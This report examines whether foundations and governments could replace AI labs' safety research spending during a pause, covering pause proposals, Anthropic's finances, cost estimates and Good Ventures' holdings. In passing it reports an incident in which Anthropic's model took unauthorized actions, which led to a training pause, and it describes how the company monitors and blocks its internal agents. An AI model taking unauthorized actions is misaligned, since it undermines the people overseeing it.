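# Replacing AI companies' safety spending with philanthropic and public money during a pause

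## What a pause would stop and who pays for AI safety research now

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of it is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The rest is evaluation (testing what a model can do and how it behaves), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and safeguards against misuse, such as filters that catch requests for help with biological weapons.

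Much of this research concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies, known as labs, develop them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A lab trains a model on thousands of specialized chips, using enormous amounts of data to adjust the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The lab then runs the finished model for customers, which is called inference. Training, inference and research experiments all draw on the same stock of computing capacity, or compute.

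In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Others want a pause, an enforced stop to developing models more capable than existing ones. Either policy raises the question of who would fund safety research, because the companies that would have to slow down or stop now pay for much of it.

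### Who pays for safety research?

Labs, philanthropists and governments do.

Labs hire safety researchers and give them compute and access to models that nobody outside has seen. They pay for this with money from investors and with revenue from subscriptions and from businesses that build products on the models. A leading lab now has very large sums to draw on. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of Anthropic's October 2026 application to sell shares to the public, reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

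Philanthropic money reaches researchers in several ways. A foundation makes grants from its endowment, a pool of assets that usually came from one family or company. Its payout rate is the share of those assets it gives away each year, and American law requires most private foundations to pay out roughly 5%. Some donors instead use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account to which they irrevocably give money or shares. They take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants from the account later, sometimes years later. Other donors have only pledged to give in the future.

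Governments fund AI safety research through grants and through public institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, that test advanced models and study their risks. This money comes from taxes, so a fall in AI share prices does not reduce it directly, though the fall can lower tax receipts and change what politicians are willing to fund.

### The halt in Plan S

"Slowing down AI" can mean several things. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing in particular would mean or how to carry it out. Three proposals are specific enough to compare, and they would affect a lab's income quite differently.

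The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty, now often called Plan S, under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that might last decades. They measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

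- Governments would forbid any run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the approval of inspectors on site. Smaller ones would need none.
- Nobody could put more than 10²³ operations into the further training of a model that already exists.

The signatories would also ban some research, chiefly into better ways of training general-purpose models and into more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues say the ban is needed because the computation required to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year, so a limit on computation alone would soon stop working. The treaty's technical body could still authorize specialized training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft.

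Labs could still sell existing models under supervision. Scher and colleagues would let monitored data centers go on "running old models" and see legitimate reasons to keep up services such as the existing versions of ChatGPT. But owners would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) into declared facilities, and they would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. A lab might therefore have less capacity to sell in the first months, and after that it would be selling a product it could update only slightly.

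A more serious doubt is whether labs could keep selling their best models during a pause, and it has grown since the draft came out. Scher and colleagues were writing about the models of August 2025, which they judged could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warned that once a model could cause a catastrophe in use, or could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a halt agreed now would probably come with restrictions on the best existing models, which labs would most want to keep selling.

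### Moving compute away from capabilities research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes leaving training legal but limiting how much of a company's compute goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish each category's share of compute for an independent auditor to verify. The company would then shift compute out of capabilities research and development (R&D). The paper gives this example:

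| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (models that watch for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The figures are hypothetical. The missing one or two percentage points are customer traffic that the company later trains on, which Larsen and Dean count as capabilities work.

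Here labs could sell much more access to both existing models and new ones, though new ones would arrive more slowly. In the example, compute for customers grows about 2.7 times, as do safeguards and non-capabilities R&D. Customers might not buy that much more at current prices.

Larsen and Dean class a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even when it also makes them safer. The rise from 4% to 11% therefore does not mean that safety research would nearly triple. Plenty of alignment work makes models both safer and more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and also a better product. This kind of research would have to fit under the cap, while work with no effect on capabilities could expand.

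Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the runaway phase in which AI rapidly improves AI, by one year. They think a year is most likely too little, and would use it to set up something more durable, either Plan S or the "Plan A" that Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments hold off superintelligence until 2040.

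Extra compute for safety can come from customers instead of capabilities research. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a regulator that can take it from either in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the model, safety work that uses compute taken from customers and is concentrated early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more hopeful starting assumption. Those starting probabilities are inputs to the model, so the size of the drop is more informative than the level. Gan measures the burden as services that customers lose, but for a lab these are lost sales, so expanding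 safety work this way puts more strain on the budget that pays for it.

### Pacing without a stop

Amodei's proposal is the mildest. In the September essay he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models while outside evaluators check that they do. He proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

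In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI's benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He asked for legislation on five points: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier generally. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later models.

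None of this stops a lab from selling the models it has. The waiting period applies to a lab's use of a model in its own research, not to sales, so the lab could also sell new models unless the government blocked a release as an unacceptable risk. The delays are also short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has committed to a trial period of 14 days, which would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The company has also delayed one large training run by six weeks, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation by two or three days. Lifland considers such steps far too small. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly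 only if the talks failed.

### Why existing customers matter

A lab that keeps its customers still has income to pay its safety staff, and it may have researchers to spare. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a voluntary pause in which one lab stops capabilities research and moves its researchers to alignment and product work instead of firing them. Under an enforced halt, every lab would be in that position, and none would have to fear losing customers to a rival's next model.

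Labs that could afford to keep funding safety research during a pause might still choose not to. They have signed contracts for computing power on the assumption of rapid growth, and Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. A company with stalled growth and bills of that size would look for savings. It would still need safeguards on the products it sells, but research on controlling much more powerful models would be easier to cut if the law forbade the company to build them.

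How much safety spending outsiders would have to replace depends heavily on the policy. Under Amodei's pacing it could be close to nothing, since labs would keep earning revenue and regulators would require more safety work from them. Reallocation could increase the labs' own safety work. The gap could become large under a halt like Plan S, especially if governments also restricted the use of existing models.

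### How a pause could reach donors first

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. Investors estimate those profits year by year and discount the later ones, because money later is worth less than money now and the estimates may be wrong. The share price is roughly the sum of these discounted profits. If profits grow at a steady rate *g* and investors want a yearly return *r* that is higher than *g*, the sum is next year's profit divided by (*r* − *g*).

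A hypothetical company will earn $1 billion next year, and its investors want a 10% annual return. If they expect profits to grow 6% a year forever, the company is worth $1 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.06), or $25 billion. If a pause persuades them that profits will stay flat, it is worth $1 billion ÷ 0.10, or $10 billion. The owners' stake loses 60% of its value, although next year's profit is unchanged. Investors in real AI companies expect growth much faster than 6%, so those companies' valuations could fall further. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the core of its business plan is AI that improves AI, which a halt would prohibit.

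Many donors to AI safety hold shares in companies whose value depends mainly on AI. They could therefore have less to give as soon as investors start to expect a pause, while the labs' revenue holds up for months or years. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

A small version of this happened in September 2026. Amodei published his first essay on a Saturday, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call for a slowdown. The following Monday, the Nasdaq fell 1%, as CBS News reported in *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Companies closely tied to AI fell much more. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, dropped 10% and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix more than 6%, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).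 Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which have large businesses besides AI, were down only slightly before the American market opened.

One day's trading is weak evidence of how markets would react to a real pause. The essay was not the only news, since investors had also just read a resigning Anthropic researcher's accusation that the labs were gambling with people's lives. Still, the essay only proposed the mildest of the three policies, and no law required it. Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded, so that Monday's prices provide no direct evidence about the holdings that matter most to some of the newer donors.

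### Four questions for every funder

Whether foundations and governments could fill the gap comes down to the same four questions for each of them.

- How much money does the funder have? The yardstick is the replacement cost, what outside funders would have to pay each year to keep up the safety research that labs fund now. Headline totals often add cash, shares and pledges together, and a donor can usually walk away from a pledge.
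- How much of it would survive a pause? A foundation with $10 billion, of which $8 billion is in AI shares, has $6 billion left if those shares lose half their value. One that sold its shares beforehand still has all $10 billion.
- How fast can the funder spend it? At a payout rate of 5%, $10 billion yields $500 million a year. Shares can also be stuck behind a lock-up, a period after a stock market listing in which insiders may not sell. And a research field has a limited absorptive capacity: it can spend only so much extra money well in a given time, because it takes years to train researchers and build organizations.
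- Does the money buy what lab money buys? Lab money buys staff, compute and access to models. An outside funder can match salaries and rent chips, if the terms of the pause leave chips to rent. Access is different, since a lab can refuse to let outsiders study the inner workings of its unreleased models whatever they offer to pay.

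## Anthropic's safety budget and the cost of replacing it

To judge whether they could replace the labs' safety spending, foundations and governments need to know roughly how large it is. None of the leading labs appears to publish a safety budget, but Anthropic comes closest. In September 2026 it disclosed what share of its research compute goes to safety, and in October it opened its accounts to investors before selling shares on the stock market. The two disclosures allow a rough estimate of its safety budget, with guesses for the inputs it has not disclosed.

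### What does the 6% figure cover?

Safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026. The company published this estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Anthropic tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

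The 6% is a share of R&D compute, which excludes chips that serve customers, so safety research's share of all Anthropic's compute is smaller. If R&D used half of the total, safety research would use 3%.

Anthropic calls the estimate conservative, for reasons that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company left out research that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs its misuse classifiers. It also said that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute is a poor guide to the overall effort. A researcher studying the inner workings of a small model may need only a few chips for weeks.

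Where to draw the line between safety and capabilities work depends on what the spending estimate is for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for regulators and would rather label a harmless project as capabilities work than let a capabilities project pass as safety. That strictness makes sense for a limit that companies will try to get around. But a funder who used the same definition to estimate what alignment research costs would get too low a figure, because it leaves out work that somebody would still have to pay for.

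News reports disagree about what a second number from the same post, 12%, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven R&D, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as AI-driven R&D's share of all R&D compute. The estimate here does not use this number.

One week is weak evidence for a whole year because a lab's compute use varies with its training schedule. A large training run lowers the safety share by raising total R&D compute, even if the amount of safety work stays the same. A pause in training has the opposite effect. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.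 If a lab with a 6% safety share halts half of its other R&D and keeps its safety work constant, the share rises to 11%. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes that still need independent verification, and expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing.

### What do the accounts show?

Anthropic filed its application to sell shares, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue reached $17 billion, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss.

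| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.8 billion | $3.4 billion | 70% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

*Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) gives revenue for the first two quarters. The research firm Sacra gives compute costs of $9.863 billion for the third quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months. Compute's shares of revenue in the second and third quarters come from 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). The compute costs for the first two quarters are calculated from these figures.

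The main obstacle to an estimate is that these costs cover both research and serving customers. R&D World's figure for Anthropic's R&D spending in the first half of the year, $9.74 billion, helps a little. Anthropic's entire compute bill for those six months was about $8.9 billion, and part of that went on serving customers. So a good deal of the R&D budget must have paid for something other than compute, probably staff salaries and shares.

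Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Its operating loss, which includes computing costs, was only $567 million. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in Rubio-Licht (2026), *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, that computing costs caused most of the net loss. According to Mowshowitz, the first half's loss of about $80 billion was an accounting effect of Anthropic's rising share price, which required the company to raise the recorded value of notes that convert into shares. The third-quarter net loss probably has a similar cause. The operating loss includes about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations, without which the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

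### Estimating the replacement cost

The cost of replacing Anthropic's safety research has two parts:

replacement cost = (safety share of R&D compute × yearly R&D compute bill) + (safety staff × cost per person)

Only some of the inputs have a published basis. The table gives a low and a high case.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly compute bill | $25 billion | $40 billion | Reported. Low: first nine months of 2026 at a yearly rate. High: third quarter at a yearly rate |
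| Part of the bill that goes to R&D | 40% | 60% | Assumption |
| Yearly R&D compute bill | $10 billion | $24 billion | Calculation |
| Safety share of R&D compute | 6% | 10% | Low: Anthropic's estimate. High: assumption, to allow for research that also improves capabilities |
| Safety compute | $0.6 billion | $2.4 billion | Calculation |
| Safety staff | 200 | 600 | Assumption |
| Yearly cost per person | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | Assumption |
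| Staff costs | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion | Calculation |
| Replacement cost | $0.7 billion | $3.3 billion | Calculation |

The low estimate of the cost per person is roughly what a well-paying nonprofit might spend on a researcher, including overheads. The high estimate assumes the funder has to compete with a lab that pays partly in shares. A pause would weaken that competition by making the shares worth less.

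Compute makes up most of the total in both cases. Doubling the staff in the high case to 1,200 would add $0.9 billion but would not change the general picture. The most uncertain input is the share of compute spending that goes to R&D. If that share were 40% to 60%, R&D compute would have cost $3.6 billion to $5.4 billion in the first half of 2026, leaving $4.4 billion to $6.2 billion of the R&D budget for everything else. That is a lot for pay, even including stock, so the true share could be above 60%. Each additional ten percentage points adds $0.4 billion to the high case.

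A funder might pay a different price for compute than Anthropic does. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5 billion of short-term compute, which 钛媒体 reports was considerably more expensive than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. A foundation that rented chips for a year or two would normally pay those short-term prices. But labs would have far less use for their chips during a pause, so prices might collapse. If compute cost half as much, the high case would fall from $3.3 billion to $2.1 billion.

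The estimate will also soon be out of date. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Even 6% of that total would have been only $26 million, which a single large foundation could have paid. If compute spending keeps growing fourfold each year and the safety share holds steady, a pause that begins a year later will leave a gap in compute funding about four times as large.

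IT之家 reported that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. If safety research follows the same trend, a funder will also need relatively less money for salaries and more for running models.

### Which safety work would still matter without new models?

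Some of this work exists because Anthropic keeps releasing products, and nobody outside the company would need to take it over.

Misuse filters, which Anthropic excludes from its 6%, are the simplest case. A lab would keep paying for them as long as it sold its models, and would no longer need them if it stopped selling.

Without new releases, there would be little need for pre-release testing, which is hurried and requires staff and compute at short notice. Evaluators would still have reason to test existing models, because users find new uses for them and attackers find new ways around their safeguards.

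A lab also has to monitor the AI agents it uses internally. In August 2026, Anthropic's real-time monitor checked more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most serious to human reviewers, according to IT之家. The amount of this safety work needed depends on how much research the agents are doing, so a ban on most of that research would reduce it.

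The rest is alignment and interpretability research whose value does not depend on the next launch. During a pause, researchers would still want to know how to detect deception in a model, tell what goals training has given it, and supervise systems that are better than people at the task being supervised. These questions are a large part of why people want a pause.

Any estimate of how much of the budget would still be worthwhile during a pause is a guess. If it is half in the low case and 80% in the high case, replacing that spending would cost between $350 million and $2.6 billion a year. Supporters of a pause would probably want to spend more, since they hope to use the extra time to do more safety research than labs do now.

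### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other labs disclose less. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. As summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, almost half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. They do not show what OpenAI spent on safety.

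In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI, and it disbanded the team less than a year later. A pledge like this is much less informative than figures on how much compute researchers have used.

Google DeepMind's costs are part of the accounts of Alphabet, its much larger parent company. Its safety headcount, safety compute and safety budget are unknown, as are OpenAI's.

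A lab's publications are an unreliable guide to its safety budget. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares labs by the share of their research posts that an AI model classified as safety work. Commenters pointed out that the analysis seems to have missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment site. They also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share, and that the labs all keep most of their work on improving language models private. A high share of safety papers may therefore mean only that a lab is secretive about its other research.

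In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes as a first step toward pacing that every frontier company publish audited compute breakdowns like the ones Larsen and Dean describe, with safety R&D listed separately. The breakdowns would also give funders comparable figures for half of the formula, so they would mainly still need staff numbers.

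Until then, any total for the industry rests on an arbitrary assumption. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind together spend as much on safety research as Anthropic, replacing all three budgets would cost between $1.4 billion and $6.6 billion a year, or between $0.7 billion and $5.3 billion excluding work tied to new products. This could overestimate the two rivals' spending, since Anthropic has made safety a larger part of its public identity, or underestimate it, since both are big companies.

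### Would Anthropic keep paying?

Philanthropists and governments would have nothing to replace if the labs kept funding safety research themselves. Anthropic does not seem to be drawing on its $131 billion in cash to cover operating costs. Sacra reports that its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025.

The usual figure for Anthropic's compute commitments, $800 billion, is out of date. Rubio-Licht found more than $895 billion in the November 2 amendment. A week later, purchase commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

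If a pause stopped Anthropic's growth, a simple projection puts its shortfall through the end of 2030 at about $185 billion, some $54 billion more than its cash on hand. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October. If it stayed there, the company would take in about $344 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. It would owe $452 billion under its commitments. Sacra's figures put its other running costs, excluding pay in shares, at about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, and these would add $78 billion if they stayed the same. If restrictions on the best existing models halved revenue, the shortfall would be nearly twice as large.

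A company could normally cover such a gap by selling shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so $54 billion would be less than 6% of the company. If a pause cut the valuation by 60%, the same sum would be 14% of the company, and there might be few buyers.

Revenue could also fall quickly. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic told investors that most of its revenue depends on customer usage and that long-term contracts cover little of it. The company said it needs significant revenue growth to meet its obligations. Blodget calculates that revenue barely grew between July and September, although the October figure suggests growth has since picked up.

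The best financial argument for continued funding is that safety research is cheap compared with these bills. At $3.3 billion a year, it would cost $14 billion by the end of 2030, less than 3% of what Anthropic would have to pay out, so cutting it would not rescue the company. But companies in trouble cut small budgets as well as large ones.

Compute, the largest part of the estimate, might cost Anthropic almost nothing extra, because it has already committed to paying for the chips. If a pause kept it from training larger models and nobody wanted to rent the spare capacity, Anthropic could give safety researchers far more compute than they have today without spending more. The terms of the pause would have to allow this use of the chips, which under Plan S means that inspectors could verify the work.

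Anthropic also has legal and reputational reasons to continue. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside those of shareholders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety first among the five goals by which the company assesses itself. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, it named safety and interpretability research among the uses of the money.

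None of these obliges Anthropic to spend any particular amount on safety. Directors can balance shareholders' interests against the public's in many ways, and a board facing hundreds of billions of dollars in bills could reasonably decide that survival comes first. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and that the filing plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. The weeks without training this summer are some evidence that Anthropic would make such sacrifices, but it was growing and had plenty of cash at the time.

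A funder might therefore do better to negotiate with a struggling lab than to rebuild its research elsewhere. If Anthropic supplied idle chips and access to its models, outside donors would pay only the staff costs, between $100 million and $900 million a year. But they would depend on Anthropic to keep providing the chips and access.

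## Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and other established AI safety donors

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give more to AI safety than any other philanthropists. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and in 2011 the couple launched a foundation, Good Ventures, to give it away. Good Ventures has no staff. A separate organization, Coefficient Giving, compares causes, looks for recipients and recommends grants, most of which Good Ventures funds. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

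Tuna, who chairs Coefficient, said in Stanford PACS's interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz built it with the charity evaluator GiveWell instead of hiring foundation staff, and always wanted other donors to use its research too. The couple have now given away more than $5 billion. Other donors still supply a small part of the money Coefficient directs, over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that went to all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

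### How much goes to AI safety?

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about six times as much as two years earlier, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Grants committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion (expected) |
| Technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million | – |

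In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. This was faster than its leadership had predicted. In the March letter, chief executive Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff would spend much of their time creating organizations that could absorb large sums later. By May, Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*).

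Only part of this money pays for the kind of research that labs do, because Coefficient also funds policy work, journalism about AI and programs that train new researchers. Technical research made up 45% of the AI total in 2025. At that share, it would receive about $450 million in 2026.

Replacing Anthropic's safety research would cost an estimated $0.7 billion to $3.3 billion a year, which is the same order of magnitude as Coefficient's AI budget. But that budget already supports researchers outside the labs, so Good Ventures would have to add money or drop existing grantees to fund the research now done inside the labs as well.

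### What does Good Ventures own?

The best public evidence is the tax filings of Good Ventures Foundation, the couple's private foundation. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarizes them up to June 2024:

| Year to June | Gifts received | Charitable disbursements | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $270 million | $168 million | $4.4 billion |
| 2022 | $170 million | $344 million | $4.0 billion |
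| 2023 | $1,911 million | $338 million | $5.9 billion |
| 2024 | $801 million | $377 million | $7.9 billion |

The foundation received $3.2 billion over these four years, presumably from the couple, and paid out $1.2 billion. In the last year, it paid out just under 5% of its assets.

The couple almost certainly give through other vehicles too. The foundation's disbursements from 2013 to June 2024 total only $1.6 billion, and larger grants since then probably do not explain the whole gap between that and $5 billion. The foundation's assets are therefore the minimum the couple have set aside for charity.

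The summaries do not list shares by company. Intellispect, a site that repackages tax data, has a balance sheet that matches the foundation's June 2022 total of $4.0 billion. It lists $2.2 billion of that as "other" investments. A full return normally includes a list of stocks, but shares held through a fund or partnership can be reported in a category like this.

The couple were among Anthropic's earliest investors. A spokesman for them said they had moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, but he declined to name the nonprofit. The *New York Times* reported this on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, in an article quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

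The stake was reportedly worth about $500 million at the time (Washington Examiner, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*). In a September 2026 social media post, Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, put it at more than $7.7 billion and wrote that Good Ventures Foundation held the shares and that they made up most of its portfolio. He may be right, but ProPublica's data end before the transfer, and the spokesman has not confirmed his claims.

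Bass's figure is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in a March 2025 funding round. If the $500 million estimate dates from about then, the stake was roughly 0.8% of the company. The same share would be worth about $7.8 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

Anthropic has since become far more valuable, and was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on November 19 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). On the same assumptions, the stake would be worth $14.2 billion. That is probably too high, because Anthropic has issued many new shares since early 2025, which shrinks the percentage that earlier investors own. If this reduced the couple's percentage by 30%, the stake would be worth about $10 billion. These estimates assume that the nonprofit has not sold any shares.

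**Meta and Asana.** Moskovitz's fortune began with shares in Facebook, now Meta, and he later co-founded Asana, which makes software for managing work. No public source reliably shows how much of either company he or the foundation still owns. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written site that misdates the Anthropic transfer, reports that Bloomberg cut its estimate of his wealth by about $18 billion in May 2025. Bloomberg reportedly removed his Meta stake because company filings no longer confirmed it. If the report is accurate, the uncertainty about his Meta shares exceeds the foundation's last published assets.

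Neither Meta's nor Asana's value depends mainly on AI. Meta spends heavily on AI but earns its money from advertising. A pause might even help Asana, since investors have worried that AI agents will replace software like its own.

### What would an 80% fall in lab valuations do?

In October 2026 Austin Chen, a co-founder of the charitable funding platform Manifund, asked how likely the labs' valuations were to fall by 80% and how exposed AI safety donors were to such a fall.

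For Good Ventures, the answer to the second question depends on the value of the Anthropic stake and of the foundation's other assets. The table assumes that the foundation holds the stake and that its other assets are still worth $7.9 billion and include no AI shares.

| | Stake worth $7.7 billion | Stake worth $14.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $15.6 billion | $22.1 billion |
| Share in AI equity | 49% | 64% |
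| Total after an 80% fall in Anthropic | $9.5 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Loss | 39% | 51% |

Good Ventures would lose a huge sum but would still have more than it had in June 2024. Even after an 80% fall, the stake would be worth at least three times as much as when the couple gave it away.

These proportions of AI equity could be too low or too high. If the other assets include broad stock funds, some of that money is also invested in AI companies and would lose value in the same crash. If the couple still have billions in Meta shares that they intend to donate, AI equity is a smaller part of what they can eventually give.

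As for Chen's first question, an 80% fall from $1.75 trillion would leave Anthropic worth $350 billion. Investors valued it at $380 billion as recently as February 2026, according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, an AI newsletter whose main funder is Coefficient. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, even though no law stopped internet companies from improving their products. A halt like Plan S would remove much of the growth that Anthropic's investors are paying for, so a fall of this size seems quite possible.

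Good Ventures could protect itself by selling shares and buying bonds, but it would have to do so before investors began to expect a pause. A private foundation pays only 1.39% tax on its investment gains, so moving billions of dollars this way would cost little. Any lock-up on the shares would have to end first.

### How a loss would reach grantees

A foundation's grants do not necessarily fall when its assets do. In the year to June 2022, Good Ventures Foundation's assets fell by 9% while its disbursements doubled.

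But rising assets have led to more giving. GiveWell reported that Coefficient gave two financial reasons for renewing its support of GiveWell's recommended charities with $175 million for 2026: Good Ventures had more assets available, and it wanted to spend them faster. A crash would remove only the first reason.

How much Good Ventures gave after a crash would depend mostly on its payout rate. The law requires a foundation to pay out roughly 5% of the average value of its investments over the year, so the required amount falls when markets do. If Good Ventures paid out only 5% of the $9.5 billion to $10.8 billion that the table shows it would have left, it would give about $500 million a year across all its causes.

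It now gives much more than that. Besides the $1 billion for AI safety, Coefficient had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by the time of its announcement, and in July it raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Together these come to about $2.2 billion, or 10% to 14% of the assets before a crash. Some of the money comes from other donors, and the GiveWell commitment may cover more than one year.

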